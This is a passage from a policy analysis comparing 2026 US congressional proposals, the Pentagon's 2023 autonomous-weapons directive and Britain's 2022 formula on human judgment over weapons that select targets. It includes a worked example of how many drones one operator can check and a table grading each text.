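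The duty to keep records of target-selection data and logic adds much more. Kelly's version also covers "human operator actions", in enough detail for a review after the attack. The Arms Control Association's summary mentions only the data and the logic. Investigators might learn from software logs that a program picked a building because of an old label, but they would need a record of the operator's actions to learn that she approved the target in four seconds. Negotiators should keep "human operator actions" in the text.

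The draft would write senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by memo. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address waivers for urgent military need. One lawyer could argue that the department cannot waive a duty Congress has imposed, but that reading might keep an urgently needed defence from troops under attack. Another could argue that Congress adopted the existing review together with its waiver, which would keep the waiver open-ended. The time-limited waiver proposed earlier would avoid both problems.

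The testing clause largely repeats the directive's language about realistic conditions and adaptive enemies, but it makes the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for the result. Systems must be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". An engineer could claim to have minimized failures with a failure rate of 1 per cent, or of 10 per cent if no affordable design did better.

The incident repository, which would track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, is more useful. In Kelly's version, units must report any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed because the crew refused the proposal. The department would model the reporting on aviation safety systems and brief the defence committees twice a year. However, his bill doesn't give anyone the power to suspend a weapon based on these reports.

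The ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" is the clearest clause, and lawyers would seldom disagree about what it forbids. But few units will be tempted to break it soon, and it doesn't help an officer decide how long to study a suspected rocket launcher.

The committee combined these safeguards with encouragement to "maximize uses" of the technology. The two aims are compatible, but a commander under pressure to field more drones will find it easier to measure how much the technology is used than whether anyone's judgment was appropriate.

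### One operator with 10 weapons, then 1,000

Suppose one operator supervises 10 armed drones. As in the earlier invented example, each drone engages once every ten minutes, a check takes 15 seconds, and the operator can spend 70 per cent of her time on checks. In every ten minutes she needs 150 seconds for checks and has 420, so she can check every engagement if they are reasonably spread out.

Her commander then gives her 1,000 drones with the same software. Their engagements need 15,000 seconds of checks every ten minutes, and she still has 420. She can check 28 engagements, and the other 972 go ahead unexamined. If 1 per cent of engagements are wrongful, that is about ten every ten minutes, and on average she will see fewer than one of them. Checking every engagement would take about 36 operators.

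The Senate draft's equipment requirements could give the same result for both forces. Her screen displays all 1,000 drones, a button stops any or all of them, the data arrive, and the system records every selection. A lawyer for the department could say that the system allows supervision and intervention. Only the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is left to distinguish the two forces. The draft, as published accounts describe it, doesn't help reviewers apply that phrase, so one might find that nobody exercised judgment over the 972 attacks, while another might find that the commander did so when he set the drones' area and target type.

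The larger force might not need new tests either. Kelly's bill requires them after a significant software update or a change in the operational environment, and adding 990 drones is neither.

NOTUS found that the Senate text doesn't detail what human judgment would look like, and none of the published accounts mentions a minimum review time, a ratio of weapons to operators or a maximum error rate. Kelly's bill contains none of these either, and its only figures are deadlines and reporting intervals. But it orders the test office to publish standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". Such a benchmark could limit how many drones an operator may supervise, if the office chose to measure that.

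Congress could require a limit without guessing the number:

"An operator may supervise only as many weapons as tests have shown operators can supervise while still stopping wrongful attacks in time. A force with more weapons per operator than this must either add operators or obtain approval to use the weapons unsupervised."

The second sentence prevents the department from citing a supervisor who can't keep up, and the tighter limits for unsupervised weapons would then apply.

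Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a more prescriptive law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit it. An expiry date would help with outdated rules, but Congress may fail to renew a good rule because of an unrelated dispute. An annex of figures that the department can adjust would be safer.

### How the rival bills differ

Kelly introduced his bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. It differs most from the committee's draft in who can stop a weapon. The committee would write the review by senior Pentagon officials into law. Under Kelly's bill, no weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision could enter service until the director of the test office certified it. The office would also have to commission an independent attempt to fool the weapon under jamming and other realistic conditions, and the bill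 contains no waiver.

That would make the decision independent of the weapon's buyer. But the test office has lost most of its authorized civilian posts, and a certificate from an overworked office may give little assurance. The emergency problem is also most severe here because there is no waiver. Congress would need to fund the office and write a narrow exception, or the first urgent case would give the Pentagon a good argument for repealing the whole section.

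Kelly's definitions also differ subtly from those in the 2023 directive. He describes an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further intervention by a "human operator", restoring the word "human", which the directive dropped from its definition. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, uses "an operator" instead, but expressly includes operator-supervised weapons. Kelly also defines "use of force", which the directive doesn't, as the application of kinetic force, whether lethal or not. His definition would therefore exclude a jammer or a program that cut a hospital's power.

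A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would ban AI from nuclear targeting as well as from the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's draft would let software choose and rank the targets as long as a person decided to launch. That person might have only minutes and would be choosing among options the software had prepared, so Gillibrand's bill leaves more of the decision to people.

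Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). According to its official title, the bill sets design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. That scope is sensible, because a person who approves a target in five seconds may be using a semi-autonomous weapon. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also introduced a bill. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text was less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

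In the U.S. House of Representatives, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, drafted the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), dated 15 July. It would add a section on human oversight to the permanent law on the armed forces. Its requirement covers "any use of force" with autonomous weapons, subject to exceptions. Basing the requirement on each use of force is better than basing it on the weapon's design, because the same design can leave an operator plenty of time in one attack and none in another.

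### The House committee's version

The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its draft of the defence act, which would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its autonomous-weapons policy, including Directive 3000.09. Basumallik and colleagues quote the draft's requirement that the new policy "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force". The policy would also need procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating an attack.

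This partly answers the question of who decides. After a strike on the wrong building, investigators could find three names in the file, or the same name three times. If a name was missing, they could also easily establish a breach.

The House language does much less to establish whether those people had a real chance to judge. The file will be complete even if it names one captain as the supervisor of 1,000 drones. The word "existing" is also a problem, because a policy can preserve present responsibility without increasing it as the number of weapons grows.

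The two committees' texts fit together well. Negotiators could combine the Senate's requirement to keep records with the House's requirement to name people. The file would then show who approved an attack, what evidence that person opened and how many other weapons he or she was supervising at the time. An inspector could use it to tell whether that person was able to exercise judgment over the attack.

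### Where the bill stands

The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The Republican majority had accepted the human-judgment language into the base text, so the language had support from both parties. But on 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's objections, reported in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, were to Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, not to its rules on AI.

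The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. On 27 July, the Senate resumed considering whether to take up its own bill, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

Normally each chamber passes its own version of a bill before they negotiate, but they can skip that step when a bill stalls. For fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2025, the Senate never passed its version, and the leaders of the two committees negotiated a compromise text that both chambers then approved. The human-judgment clauses could become law the same way, or the negotiators could drop them in private without any senator having to vote against them.

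The bill's prospects were still unclear in early December. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also contains a section creating a command for robotic and autonomous systems, which the Pentagon wants. But the planners of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command were evidently not counting on Congress, since Vincent reported that their November memo allowed for the possibility that no legislation would pass.

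This Congress can pass the bill until its term ends on 3 January 2027. Both versions then lapse, and the Democratic majorities elected in November would have to introduce new ones. Reed would probably reintroduce language he helped write, and might strengthen it. A Republican president could still veto the new bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

### What the reissued directive may contain

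With no reissued directive published by early December, officials' statements are the best evidence of its likely direction.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing on 19 May that the policy "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes his reasons, which included new threats and lessons from Iran. He expected the policy to change more often and to account for "different risk levels". Senator Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chaired the hearing, pointed out that the administration wanted to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion. The group develops and fields uncrewed weapons, and its budget would grow roughly 244-fold in one year. Money is a poor measure of the number of weapons, but a policy with no provision for a force that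 grows a hundredfold may soon be inadequate.

Risk levels could help define the word "levels" in the standard. For example, the directive might require a commander's decision to activate an anti-drone gun over an empty range, but a separate approval for each target in a town. If the levels determined only how many officials had to sign off, they would speed up reviews without clarifying what judgment an operator must exercise.

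Michael's examples show how hard it is to sort weapons by risk. He wants autonomous systems that find mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Neither target carries people. A mistake by the mine-hunter might wreck a fishing boat's gear, but if the interceptor misidentified a satellite launch as an attack, it could help to start a war. A scale that counted only likely deaths at the point of impact would put both systems in the lowest category.

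The administration's documents suggest that it prefers speed. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). The June order for the rewrite also refers to eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Neither statement shows whether the department will keep the human-judgment standard, but they make shorter reviews more likely than stricter limits on operators' workloads.

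Senator Gallego's letter of 12 June is evidence of what worried Congress, not of what the Pentagon wrote. His office published six questions and requested answers by 26 June. Besides asking about friendly fire and enemy manipulation, he asked how the department would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how often it told allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing civilian harm, which is a good question after Minab.

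In his letter, he warned against curtailing commanders' and operators' judgment. But none of his six questions was about what level of judgment the new text would require, so Hegseth could answer them all fully and still leave the central phrase undefined. It would have helped to also ask how many weapons one operator may supervise and what test evidence would support that number.

A report to Congress may arrive first. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI and ordered it to report by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues write that the committee's strategy must include guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". That phrase is broader than the human-judgment standard and no clearer. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. Both also have roles in senior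 review or its waivers, so they are well placed to explain what they have treated as appropriate.

### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a similar formula in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its policy on military AI. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on the system beforehand.

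The explanation is useful because it gives two ways to comply. But "involvement" is a weaker requirement than "judgment", since a technician who loads a target file is involved in the attack without judging it. The policy doesn't set a minimum for either method. A British commander who moved from 10 drones to 1,000 could stop supervising them individually, rely on a boundary drawn that morning and still claim that the involvement suited the context.

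In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reportedly found that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a news item from the Russian site 72news.ru, takes this claim from another Russian outlet and gives it one sentence, which is too little to establish what ministers were considering. "Choose" could mean that software would propose targets for an officer's approval, or that a weapon would select and attack them within preset limits. Neither would necessarily require Britain to change its formula, because the 2022 policy already accepts control through such limits, but the policy does little to restrain the government if it allows so large a change without amendment.

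### The texts against the four tests

The rows for the two congressional committees are based on accounts by the Arms Control Association, NOTUS, and Basumallik and colleagues. The verdicts on whether reviewers would agree are predictions, since nobody has run the trial.

| Text | Forbids realistic conduct? | Would two reviewers agree? | Would a breach show in the records? | Clear when weapons increase a hundredfold? |
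|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Partly: it bars fielding certain weapons without senior review or a waiver | On the weapon's category, often; on "appropriate" judgment, no | Partly: a missing approval would show, but a careless one might not | No |
| Senate committee's draft | Partly: it bars systems with no means of intervention, unless qualifiers weaken the rule | On equipment, usually; on judgment, no | Largely, if the records include what operators did | No limit in the published accounts |
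| Kelly's bill | Yes: it bars fielding unsupervised weapons without the test office's certificate | On the certificate, yes; on "when appropriate given system design", no | Yes, for operators' actions as well as the software's | No, unless the test office's benchmarks supply a limit |
| House committee's draft | Partly: the new policy would have to identify the people responsible | On who is responsible, yes; on how much they must do, no | A missing name would show, but an impossible workload might not | No |
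| British formula | Barely: it rules out attacks with no suitable human involvement | Unlikely | No, because it requires no particular record | No |
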